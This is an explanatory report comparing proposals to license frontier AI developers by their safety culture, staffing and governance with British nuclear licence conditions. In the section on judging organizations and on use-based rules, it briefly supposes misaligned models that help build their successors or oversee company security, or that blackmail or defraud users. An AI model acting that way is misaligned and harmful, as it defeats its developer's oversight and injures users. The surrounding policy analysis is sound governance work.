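# Safety culture and organizational capability as conditions of a frontier AI license

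## What a developer license is and why the organization would matter to it

A license is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. Governments license banks, airlines and nuclear sites, and the licensing authority can refuse, limit, suspend or revoke a license. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have discussed licenses for frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known proposals attach their rules to the models or their uses. A license could also depend on the company: how its leaders weigh safety against speed, whether it employs enough competent people, and whether an employee who thinks a decision is dangerous can get it reconsidered. Nuclear licensing is the most developed precedent for such conditions, above all in Great Britain, where the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)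 licenses and inspects nuclear sites.

### How a license differs from other instruments

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Under a reporting duty, the developer must disclose what it found and what precautions it took, but it may then release the model regardless of what the report contains. A certificate is an outside body's statement that a company or product meets a standard. Where certification is voluntary, a company without a certificate may lose customers but breaks no law.

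Liability works through the courts after someone has suffered harm, though the prospect of paying damages may make a company careful beforehand. California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in September 2024, relied partly on liability. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), the bill would have made developers submit safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", which meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to comply led to such harm. Under a license, by contrast, a company needs the regulator's approval before it starts and has to stop if the regulator withdraws it.

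*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares several of these options. Its 24 authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, doubted that voluntary certification would be enough without government. They considered two stronger measures, a supervisory authority with the power to find and punish breaches of safety standards and a license for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them. Most of a license's appeal, and most of its drawbacks, come from what happens while the regulator is undecided. Under a supervisor, the company can carry on in the meantime, whereas under a licensing body it must wait and must produce the evidence itself.

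### Licensing the developer or approving the model

An official who licenses a developer decides whether the company is fit to develop frontier AI at all, and must keep reassessing that for as long as the work continues. Under model approval, the official instead decides whether one system is safe enough to release. The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a model approval regime for advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

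Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the choice by comparing drugs with banks. After a drug leaves the factory, it usually doesn't become more dangerous because of what its maker does next. But a failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is one reason American law regulates many financial firms as firms. They see frontier AI as more like banking, because developers keep changing their systems after release and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

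Model-based rules also need to define which models they cover, and that definition is hard to keep accurate. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which generates reasoning before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It is also unclear when a model counts as new, since developers adjust existing models, combine them and wrap them in other software. A rule that applies to the company avoids much of this difficulty. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

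That sample wording determines only which companies the law covers, not what it requires of them. A statute could cover companies based on the size of one model they have trained, yet regulate their security, staffing and governance. A law can also require a developer license in addition to approvals for particular models.

### Four terms and one example

Safety culture is the shared values, attitudes and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety in practice. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The phrase spread before people agreed on its meaning, so the panel defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, by which "nuclear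 plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance", as an overriding priority. The IAEA's 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), refers to "protection and safety" and no longer mentions plants. ONR's *Safety Culture* adds that much of safety culture consists of assumptions people no longer notice, and that workers who see their managers put production first become less likely to put safety first themselves.

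Organizational capability is more tangible. It consists of the people, skills, structure, money and authority an organization needs to understand and control its hazards. The Nuclear Institute's *Organisational Capability Working Group*, a British industry forum, defines it similarly and says its absence is a common theme in major accidents such as Bhopal and Fukushima.

Management for safety means running an organization so that its hazards stay under control. ONR's *Leadership and Management for Safety Reviews* (2022) divides it into four principles: leadership, a capable organization, decision making and learning.

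Internal challenge is scrutiny of safety decisions by people inside the organization who are independent of the decision-makers. Under ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), an independent challenger should have no line responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it and no earlier part in shaping the decision. ONR also wants challengers to have access to the organization's top leaders and to be able to advise management to halt work.

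Suppose an AI company has a good written procedure. Before any new model is used inside the company, a safety team must run a fixed set of tests and a director must sign the results. But the team has four people for work that needs ten, and managers give poor ratings to anyone who delays a launch.

The shortage of testers is a failure of capability, while the habit of punishing delay is a failure of culture that will teach staff not to cause delays, regardless of the safety policy. Management for safety includes the procedure, but it also includes noticing that the tests keep running late and acting on it, which nobody does. Internal challenge is missing too if no one outside the launch team can ask why the director signed half-finished results. An inspector who read only the procedure would find nothing wrong. Hiring six more testers would fix the shortage, but all ten would still be afraid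 to cause delays and may simply produce clean results faster.

The 1991 panel anticipated this problem. It held that good practices are not enough when people carry them out mechanically, and it expected every organization that read its advice to reply, "But this is what we do already". Official usage, however, does not separate capability from culture as clearly as the example does. The IAEA treats staffing and management structure as part of the framework for safety culture. ONR treats capability as part of management, and in June 2025 guidance it describes its four management principles as also identifying the characteristics of a safety culture. The separation still matters for a license because an inspector can count testers directly but has to infer whether people are afraid.

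### The argument for judging the organization

The argument starts from the limits of testing. Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, and that a released model's risk can change as people find ways to enhance it. The same model often performs better when it has more time to think, and dozens of small models working together may do what none of them could do alone, so testing one configuration does not show that another is safe. But on its own, this premise supports better tests at least as much as it supports inspecting companies.

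A further premise is that some hazards arise before release or have little to do with any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give several examples. A dangerous tendency may appear during training. A developer may use a powerful model internally, for example to trade on financial markets. A foreign government may steal a poorly guarded algorithm and build its own systems with it, or an unvetted employee may sabotage safety-critical systems. A model whose aims differ from those its developer intended may help build its successors or monitor the company's security. A regulator could catch some of these hazards by testing models before internal use as well as before release, but testing models would not reveal careless vetting of staff.

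How well a company handles all this depends on choices that can't be seen in the finished model, such as how many weeks testers get, who may stop a training run, and whether a junior researcher's doubts reach the board. A company can also quietly abolish an internal safeguard without changing the model it releases the next day. These choices shape the test results as well, because governments and the public rely on developers for much of what they know about frontier models. A regulator that trusts a company's evidence about its models is therefore also trusting the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties in a model triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

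These arguments matter only if outsiders can tell a sound organization from an unsound one. The IAEA panel conceded that attitudes are intangible, but answered that they have tangible effects an assessor can use to test them, such as whether bonuses reward output alone, whether staff have time to work without undue haste, and whether people report their own mistakes. The claim that such things affect safety is the premise most open to doubt. Nuclear bodies support it by pointing to accidents, and ONR cites the investigations of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Davis-Besse and Fukushima. This evidence is retrospective, and investigators who look for weak leadership after an accident will usually find some. The accident record also does not show how many companies with the same weaknesses never had an accident.

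These premises alone do not justify a license. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to focus on the company, but they take no position on how strict it should be. The options they describe run from disclosure, through duties such as appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the site licenses and continuous inspection used for nuclear power. The argument for the strict end depends on a judgment that the harm could be too large for any company to compensate and too sudden for a regulator to correct after the first failure.

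### The case for judging only products and results

Many people would rather have the regulator test a company's models and ignore how the company is run. They argue that the public is harmed by a system's behavior, and that staffing levels and attitudes are at best clues to that behavior. A model can be harmless even if the laboratory that built it is chaotic, or dangerous even if the laboratory is conscientious. A product test holds start-ups and large companies to the same standard, and officials don't have to judge how to run a research company, a subject on which they have no special knowledge. Developers also remain free to organize themselves in ways no regulator would have thought of.

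A related view holds that the law should regulate uses, so that developers can experiment freely and the rules apply where a system is used. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that users can seldom detect a flaw introduced in training, and that rules on use make little sense when the danger is that the system will blackmail or defraud the user. They also doubt that such rules are a light burden. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, an employer who drafted a job advertisement with a language model might have had to write an impact assessment. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) raises a different objection, that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, so the law should begin with mandatory transparency.

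Judging a developer by results is difficult when the feared result is a catastrophe, because the record stays clean until it is too late. Smaller incidents can serve as a substitute measure, as unplanned shutdowns do at a nuclear plant, but only if the company reports them honestly, and honest reporting is itself a trait of the organization. Judging by products is a stronger option, and it fits best when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. The developer then has little control over what happens with the model, and a drug is a closer comparison than a bank.

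The disagreement depends on two factual questions: how much tests of models can reveal, and whether an inspector can tell a well-run company from one that has merely rehearsed for the inspection. If tests became very good, there would still be a case for licensing developers based on their security against theft and sabotage, but that license would be much narrower than one that depends on leadership and culture.

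### The law in December 2026

No American statute makes permission to develop or release frontier AI depend on the developer's organization. According to AEI, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks (a developer's own account of how it will manage severe risks). Developers may meet some of these duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Congress has enacted no comprehensive framework, and the federal bills that Hashim and colleagues reviewed on December 4 are still proposals. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It also describes the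 administration's restrictions on certain Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026 as a de facto licensing scheme, but those restrictions applied to particular models rather than to the companies. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't license the companies either. The closest thing the United States has to an organizational standard is a voluntary White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, which six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed in September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have agreed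 to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

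## What published AI licensing proposals ask of the organization

Nearly every published plan for licensing or supervising frontier AI would make developers change something about how they are run, such as by keeping a register of incidents, guarding against disloyal employees or putting senior staff in charge of safety. Very few would let an official refuse a company a license because its leaders are reckless or its staff are afraid to object. Most of the plans put forward in 2026 would impose duties to test models or hire auditors, sometimes with a power to stop a particular model, but would not license developers.

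### Licenses proposed in 2023 and 2024

Early licensing proposals mostly concerned models. Anderljung and colleagues described a license to deploy a frontier model widely, which a developer would get and keep by meeting safety standards. The developer would have to assess the model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably people could control it, let outside experts examine it, base decisions about its release on the risk, and keep monitoring it after release. A badly run company could meet all of these standards if its model did well in the assessments, although bad management would make that less likely.

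"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) raises the concern that a deployment license alone would come too late, because thieves can take a model before release, and developers often use a model themselves or give it to paid testers first. The paper therefore suggests a further license for development, which might require a developer to protect its models from theft, keep registers of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Among further practices for frontier developers, it lists an internal audit function, an idea from general corporate risk management. It notes that either license could apply to the activity or to the company, but doesn't discuss which would be better. It considers licensing suitable only for the riskiest activities and says that imposing it on the systems of 2023 could be excessive.

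Anderljung and colleagues cite two precedents that regulate individuals more closely than their own proposal does. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, undergo security risk assessments and accept inspections. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bar individuals from serving as directors or officers of public companies, a power Anderljung and colleagues mention as one way to shut offenders out of a market. A similar power over AI companies would apply directly to their leaders, but only after misconduct.

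In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing in a short framework for an AI law. An independent oversight body would license developers of advanced models if they maintained programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could also audit applicants. Requiring a risk management program places a condition on the organization, and most later bills did not tie a license to such a program. But the senators did not explain how good the program had to be, and a company can have one that its employees don't follow.

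Smith, a policy analyst at the research organization RAND, opens *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) with a failure of corporate governance, which he takes as a sign that self-regulation has limits. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Several days later he was back and five of the six board members were gone. The license conditions Smith proposes cover information security, evaluation of the model during and after training, and monitoring once people are using it, but they don't address boards. The condition most concerned with the organization itself is a program to detect insiders who might steal or leak a model.

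Smith also describes where licenses could apply. Microsoft might need one for the data center, and OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to release it. Or the law could require a license only for release but make it depend on how safely the company had trained the model, so that a regulator could review the company's earlier conduct. He suggests the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency as the licensing body. He describes that body as an organization in more detail than he describes the developer, saying it needs its own technical staff, money, computers and the ability to act fast.

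Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts type certification, the Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for approving aircraft designs. A developer planning to train a model above a large computing threshold would first need a training authorization. To get it, the developer would give the regulator a timeline and an estimate of how the model's capabilities would progress, and the regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures. During training, the two sides would list the requirements for release and plan an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document setting out how the developer could deploy the model and what the developer had to keep doing afterwards.

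Salvador counts ineffective corporate governance among the conditions that make frontier AI more dangerous and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, but the proposed certificate covers a model rather than its developer. Type certification, which covers aircraft designs, is only part of aviation regulation. An American airline also needs its own certificate and has to fill certain management posts, including a director of safety, with qualified people. If a developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, airline certification is a closer precedent for licensing it than type certification is.

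*Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI to present a case that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence would be partly technical, covering the model's behavior, internal workings and training, and partly operational, covering areas such as information security, safety culture and the capacity to respond to an emergency. Safety culture would be evidence about risk rather than a separate test, so a regulator could refuse permission partly because of a poor culture, but a developer might also make up for one with strong technical results.

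*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposed separate licenses for large computing facilities, training runs and new applications. Its tiers depend on the scale of computing, which does not measure how well a developer is run.

### The case for regulating companies

Several of these proposals identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize this method, noting that no research had shown that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 1047. The number was a rough stand-in for "the generation after GPT-4". They accept stand-ins in general, since the law often uses them, but argue that this one keeps getting worse. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary models. Smaller models can also catch up by other means, including further training by trial and reward,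 as o1-mini did. That later training once took about 1 percent of the computing budget, and by 2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent.

Even counting the operations is hard. It is unclear whether to include the computing used when one model generates training data for another, or the computing lost when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. A future model may keep learning while people use it, so that all its computing would count as training. A model above the threshold may also be used to develop a more efficient successor that falls below it. States could reasonably resolve these questions differently. Developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would have to spend money auditing training runs to catch them, with little gain in safety.

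A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous capability or tendency. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early for that, because researchers still disagree about which behaviors matter and how to measure them. They think one of the main jobs of regulation is to help settle those questions, which a law can't do if it takes effect only after they have been answered.

Their spending threshold for companies avoids these problems. In 2025 they counted five to ten American firms at the frontier, and a firm's budget changes more slowly than its models do. A legislator with no technical training can understand the threshold. If it is set high enough, it also exempts start-ups and lets a small agency concentrate on the companies that matter most.

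Looking at the whole company can also reveal dangers that no single model presents. Suppose a developer's best model is a skilled autonomous agent, and the developer has kept knowledge of how to make biological weapons out of it, but an older, weaker model at the same company contains that knowledge. Neither model may be very dangerous alone. The danger depends on whether the company's security and internal rules keep them apart.

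The change would also simplify reporting, because nobody would have to decide whether an altered model counted as a new one. A developer would disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using. Between these reports, it would disclose any decision likely to raise the risk substantially.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their spending threshold. The first is that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under it. They reply that banking and labor law already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and that with so few firms involved, the split would be obvious. The second objection, which troubles them more, is that if dangerous capabilities became cheap, many companies and individuals far below the threshold could cause a catastrophe. They think special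 rules for the largest developers would still be necessary then, but not enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They do recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

They also leave open how strict the rules should be, and say it isn't obvious how, or even whether, to regulate things like internal governance and the detection of insider threats. They leave some room for rules about models and uses, and they call their ideas exploratory. It would therefore be a mistake to cite them in favor of refusing a license to a badly led company. They do show that a legislature would have trouble regulating leadership through a law about models.

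### The plans of 2026

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, uses both compute and financial thresholds. According to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, after publishing a longer discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The bill covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties depend on the company's spending and revenue. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

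Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a law with a model threshold and company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. But the bill keeps the weakness they pointed out, because it would not cover a developer that had spent $20 billion and kept every model below 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it.

One clause requires only registration, though it closely resembles a license. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. The clause gives officials no grounds to reject a company they consider unfit, and the fine for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a firm of this size.

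The bill's audits would examine the organization more closely. Every large developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the internal governance practices that ensure people follow it. Each year, an outside auditor would check compliance and assess the company's internal controls, including whether it had designated and empowered senior staff to carry out the framework. An auditor who took the word "empowered" seriously would have to find out whether those people could actually stop anything.

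Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's rules and governance are good enough, whereas the annual auditor checks whether the company follows its own rules. Verifiers would have access to staff and unredacted records and report at least every six months. This requirement partly answers the complaint from Americans for Responsible Innovation that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

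If a verifier finds that a company is poorly governed, it sends its report to the company and the department at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of the report, the company must send the department a summary that includes this opinion and must publish a redacted version of the report. A company that skips these steps faces penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill lists no penalty for a company that completes the steps but continues to govern itself badly, although it directs the department to write rules about when corrective action becomes mandatory.

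Under the bill's strongest power, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a particular frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This means roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying over $1 billion in property, in one incident. The order would have to describe the practices or circumstances that created the danger, so the reasons could include poor management. But the secretary could not use this power because of a record of reckless leadership unless an identifiable model also posed an imminent danger.

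The bill sets demanding organizational criteria only for the verifier's license. The department would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for its assessments. The plan would cover the technical qualifications of its staff, and the verifier would have to audit its own personnel and leadership for independence. It could lose the license if its independence were compromised. It could also lose it if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses candidly. The drafters were evidently willing to make permission depend on who staffs and leads an organization, at least for assessors.

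In September, senators debated a broader measure, which would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, an obligation known as a duty of care, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and that their draft would override state AI laws. A duty of care could cover much of how a company is organized, since an official might reasonably ask for proof that the safety team was large enough, but the blocking power, as Stan describes it, was aimed at models. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior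 Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Other proposals would let the government examine a model before release but not block it. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S.5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the developer would not need approval or have to fix the problems the agency found. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a similar framework built around a mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The center could not block a release, and the developer could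 proceed if the center missed its deadline. The institute concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the center has the staff and tools to keep up. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill for approving models, is stricter than either, but it also focuses on models rather than the organizations that develop them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the five principles Amodei wants in legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of the frontier. His outline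 includes a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Although his view of the risks seems to favor judging companies, he does not ask for a license that depends on how a company is led. Evaluators working inside a company could still observe a good deal about how it is led.

Amodei also describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily. Lotz reports that the company delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that it will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. These are good examples of organizational choices that affect safety, but a less cautious successor could reverse them.

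Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this outlook "the operational excellence theory of alignment". Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees that careless developers make the risks much worse but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If that is right, organizational criteria have a serious limit. Nobody may yet know how to make a very capable system safe, so a regulator could license an honest, well-staffed company that still fails. Such a company is more likely to notice in time that it can't solve the problem, but that helps only if it then stops or someone can make it stop.

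### What a regulator could refuse

The proposals compare as follows. Where a plan would not require permission, the second column gives the power or duty it would create.

| Proposal | License or other power | Who decides | Technical criteria | Organizational criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | License to deploy a model, perhaps also to develop one | A government body, not chosen | Capability and control tests, outside scrutiny, monitoring | Security, incident register, risk assessment before training |
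| Blumenthal and Hawley | License for developers of advanced models | Independent oversight body | Testing before deployment, data governance | Risk management and incident reporting programs |
| Smith | Licenses for hardware, training and deployment | Commerce, Energy or a new agency | Evaluations, secure hardware, monitoring | Insider threat program |
| *Certified Safe* | Approval of each large model before training and release | A federal regulator | Experiments for each agreed requirement | Security measures checked before training |
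| Wasil and colleagues | Permission based on a safety case | A regulator that sets risk thresholds | Evidence on behavior, internal workings and training | Security, safety culture, emergency response |
| ControlAI | Licenses for computing facilities, training and applications | A national regulator | Tiers based on computing power | None in the tiers themselves |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | No license proposed; a rule on which companies to cover | Left open | Left open | Possibly a chief risk officer or outside auditors |
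| FRONTIER Act | Registration, audits, emergency suspension of a model | Verifiers assess; the commerce secretary can suspend | Adequate reduction of catastrophic risk | Governance, internal controls, empowered senior staff |
| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block a model | Federal government | Safety of the model | Reasonable steps to prevent harm |
| Warner's bill | Access for testing before release | Developer decides on release | No approval needed | No approval needed |
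| Amodei | Testing and audit duties, limits on pace, power to block training | Government, with outside evaluators | Risk assessments and tests | Evaluators inside the company |

Most of the organizational criteria are things a company can show an inspector, such as a register, a program or an appointment. This is probably deliberate, since an official can check whether a register exists and a company can find out beforehand what it has to do. But a company can also meet these criteria without becoming any safer.

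The two exceptions among the licenses differ. Blumenthal and Hawley would make the license depend on a working part of the organization, though, read strictly, their proposal might require only that a risk management program exist. Wasil and colleagues would let culture itself count as one part of a larger case. The FRONTIER Act is also a partial exception, because someone outside the company would have to judge whether its governance was adequate. But that judgment leads to a report and a reply, and the government can suspend a model only in an emergency.

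Staffing and internal challenge get less attention than security. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer's framework to cover nine items, including incident response and internal governance, but not whether the developer has enough competent safety staff. Anderljung and colleagues and Salvador both favor protecting whistleblowers, which helps employees take concerns to the authorities but doesn't oblige anyone inside the company to reconsider a decision they object to. An internal audit function comes closer to requiring that, if the auditors can review a launch before it happens.

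An agency could add some of what the drafters left out. Anderljung and colleagues expected experts and officials to develop the standards over time, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and update them. The department might require a developer to show that its testers had enough time and people. But the bill wouldn't create a developer license, so the department couldn't enforce that requirement by withholding one.

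The company that has four testers doing the work of ten, and managers who punish delay, could easily comply with most of these proposals. Its written procedure would satisfy any rule that required only tests and a signature. A FRONTIER Act verifier who interviewed the testers might well judge the company's governance inadequate and recommend hiring six more. The company would then have two weeks to respond in writing, but it could keep the team at four unless the department had made the correction mandatory or found that a catastrophe was imminent.

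## How the British nuclear site licence binds the organization

If the company with four testers ran a British nuclear site, its shortage of staff alone could put it in breach of the law. Licence Condition 36 requires a license holder to keep enough staff and money to operate safely, and breaching a condition is a criminal offense. The company would also have to assess how any cut to the team would affect safety before making it, and ONR could order it to halt the cut. ONR has less legal power over culture. No license condition mentions culture, so inspectors have to address it by judging how well the company manages safety.

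### The Act, the conditions and the word "adequate"

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to install or operate certain kinds of nuclear installation without a license from ONR. Only a corporate body can hold one, and the holder can't transfer it. The Act also lets ONR attach conditions for safety or to control how the holder handles, treats and disposes of nuclear material. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) reproduces the 36 standard conditions, which range from fences and warning notices to emergency plans and decommissioning. Conditions 10, 12, 13, 17, 26 and 36 deal mainly with how the holder staffs and manages itself.

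Some licence conditions state exactly what the holder must do. More than half require it to have "adequate arrangements" for some purpose, usually worded as a duty to "make and implement" them. These compliance arrangements are the procedures the holder writes and follows to meet the condition. This is a form of goal-setting regulation, in which the rule sets the required result or standard and the company devises a method and justifies it.

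Condition 10 requires the holder to make and implement adequate arrangements for suitable training of everyone on site who is responsible for operations that may affect safety. The holder works out what each job requires, writes a training program and carries it out. ONR can require the holder to submit any part of these arrangements for approval. Once ONR has approved a part, the holder can't change it without ONR's approval. The holder can revise the rest as long as the result is still adequate.

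A licence holder can breach a condition of this kind by writing a poor procedure or by failing to follow a good one. Because the holder must "implement" its arrangements, the rules it wrote for itself become legally binding. The conditions don't define "adequate", so inspectors judge it using published guides. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), arrangements will normally need policies, systems, procedures, defined roles, competence levels and monitoring.

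The industry also helps set the standard. The Safety Directors' Forum, a body of nuclear companies, publishes a good practice guide on staffing and organizational change, and ONR belongs to the working group that maintains it. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) tells inspectors to accept arrangements consistent with that guide as sufficient for compliance. This gives companies a fairly clear idea of what will satisfy an inspector, but the drawback is that regulated firms help write the standard they must meet.

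ONR's formal powers include approvals, consents and directions. An approval stops the holder from changing a document on its own, a consent allows it to take a particular step, and a direction orders it to do something. ONR can later modify or withdraw any of these. Its most drastic power is in Condition 31, which lets it direct the holder to shut down any plant, operation or process on the site. The holder can't restart it without ONR's consent.

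### Training, qualification and supervision

Condition 10 covers more than control-room staff, because the license defines "operations" to include maintenance, examination and testing. ONR's only specific power under the condition is to approve parts of the arrangements.

Condition 12 requires the licence holder to make arrangements to ensure that only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" perform duties that may affect safety. ONR applies this to directors as well as technicians. In appropriate cases the holder must also appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations that may affect the safety of the plant. If ONR notifies the holder that it considers a duly authorised person unfit for the role, the holder must stop that person from acting in it. The condition sets no test of unfitness other than ONR's opinion.

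That power over individuals is strong but narrow, because it covers the person supervising a reactor but not the chief executive who has told the supervisor to hurry. ONR could argue that an incompetent director shows that the company's arrangements for qualified staff are inadequate, but the condition does not let ONR remove the director by notice.

Condition 26 is a single sentence that forbids the licence holder to carry out any operation that may affect safety unless suitably qualified and experienced people, appointed for the purpose, control and supervise it. It doesn't require the holder to write any arrangements or ONR to approve anything. A company that lets an unqualified manager run such an operation has broken the condition, even if its paperwork is in order. Under Condition 23, a supervisor who notices anything suggesting that an operation or plant may be unsafe must tell the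 company at once. The company must then act and have the matter recorded, investigated and reported.

### The safety committee and the management system

Condition 13 sets unusually specific rules for nuclear safety committees. The holder must set up at least one committee and refer certain matters to it for advice, including any matter affecting safety that ONR specifies. A committee needs at least seven members, one of whom must be independent of the holder's operation. At least five members must attend each meeting, including an independent one. ONR must approve the committee's terms of reference before the holder can form it. The holder must send ONR each member's qualifications, current posts and experience, and must drop any member whose appointment ONR doesn't accept.

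If the committee advises against a modification to a reactor's cooling system, the company's managers can reject the advice, but the company must notify ONR of that intention as soon as practicable and give its reasons. Whether or not it accepts the advice, it must send ONR a full record of the meeting within 14 days. Condition 13 doesn't require the company to wait for a reply, but ONR can use Condition 22 to direct it to halt the modification.

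The committee's role is advisory, but managers who override it know that ONR will hear about it, which probably makes a warning harder to suppress. This might also make some members more guarded in meetings. One independent member out of seven is a modest requirement, and the condition requires independent advice only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The condition does more to support challenge at the top of the company than to help a junior engineer with a doubt, since it gives that engineer no right to put a matter before the committee.

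Condition 17 requires the holder to establish and implement management systems that "give due priority to safety". These systems must include adequate quality management arrangements for everything that may affect safety. ONR can require the holder to submit parts of the systems for approval and to provide copies of quality records. "Due priority" is the closest any of the 36 conditions comes to the IAEA panel's idea that safety issues should get the attention their significance warrants, but it describes the management system rather than how managers behave.

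### Keeping enough competent people

Condition 36 imposes two main duties on the licence holder. Its first paragraph requires the holder to "provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources" for the safe operation of the site. This duty applies whether or not the company is changing anything. The rest of the condition requires adequate arrangements to control any change to the organization's structure or resources that may affect safety. The arrangements must classify changes by their safety significance and require documents that justify each one. ONR can direct the holder to halt a change, and the holder then needs ONR's consent to resume it.

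The condition doesn't specify staffing numbers. In practice, the holder justifies its numbers in a nuclear baseline, which documents the structure, posts, staffing and skills it needs to manage safety. The term "baseline" comes from guides such as ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), not from the condition itself. That guide describes the baseline as a formal expression of the "people safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough, and the baseline applies that kind of argument to staff.

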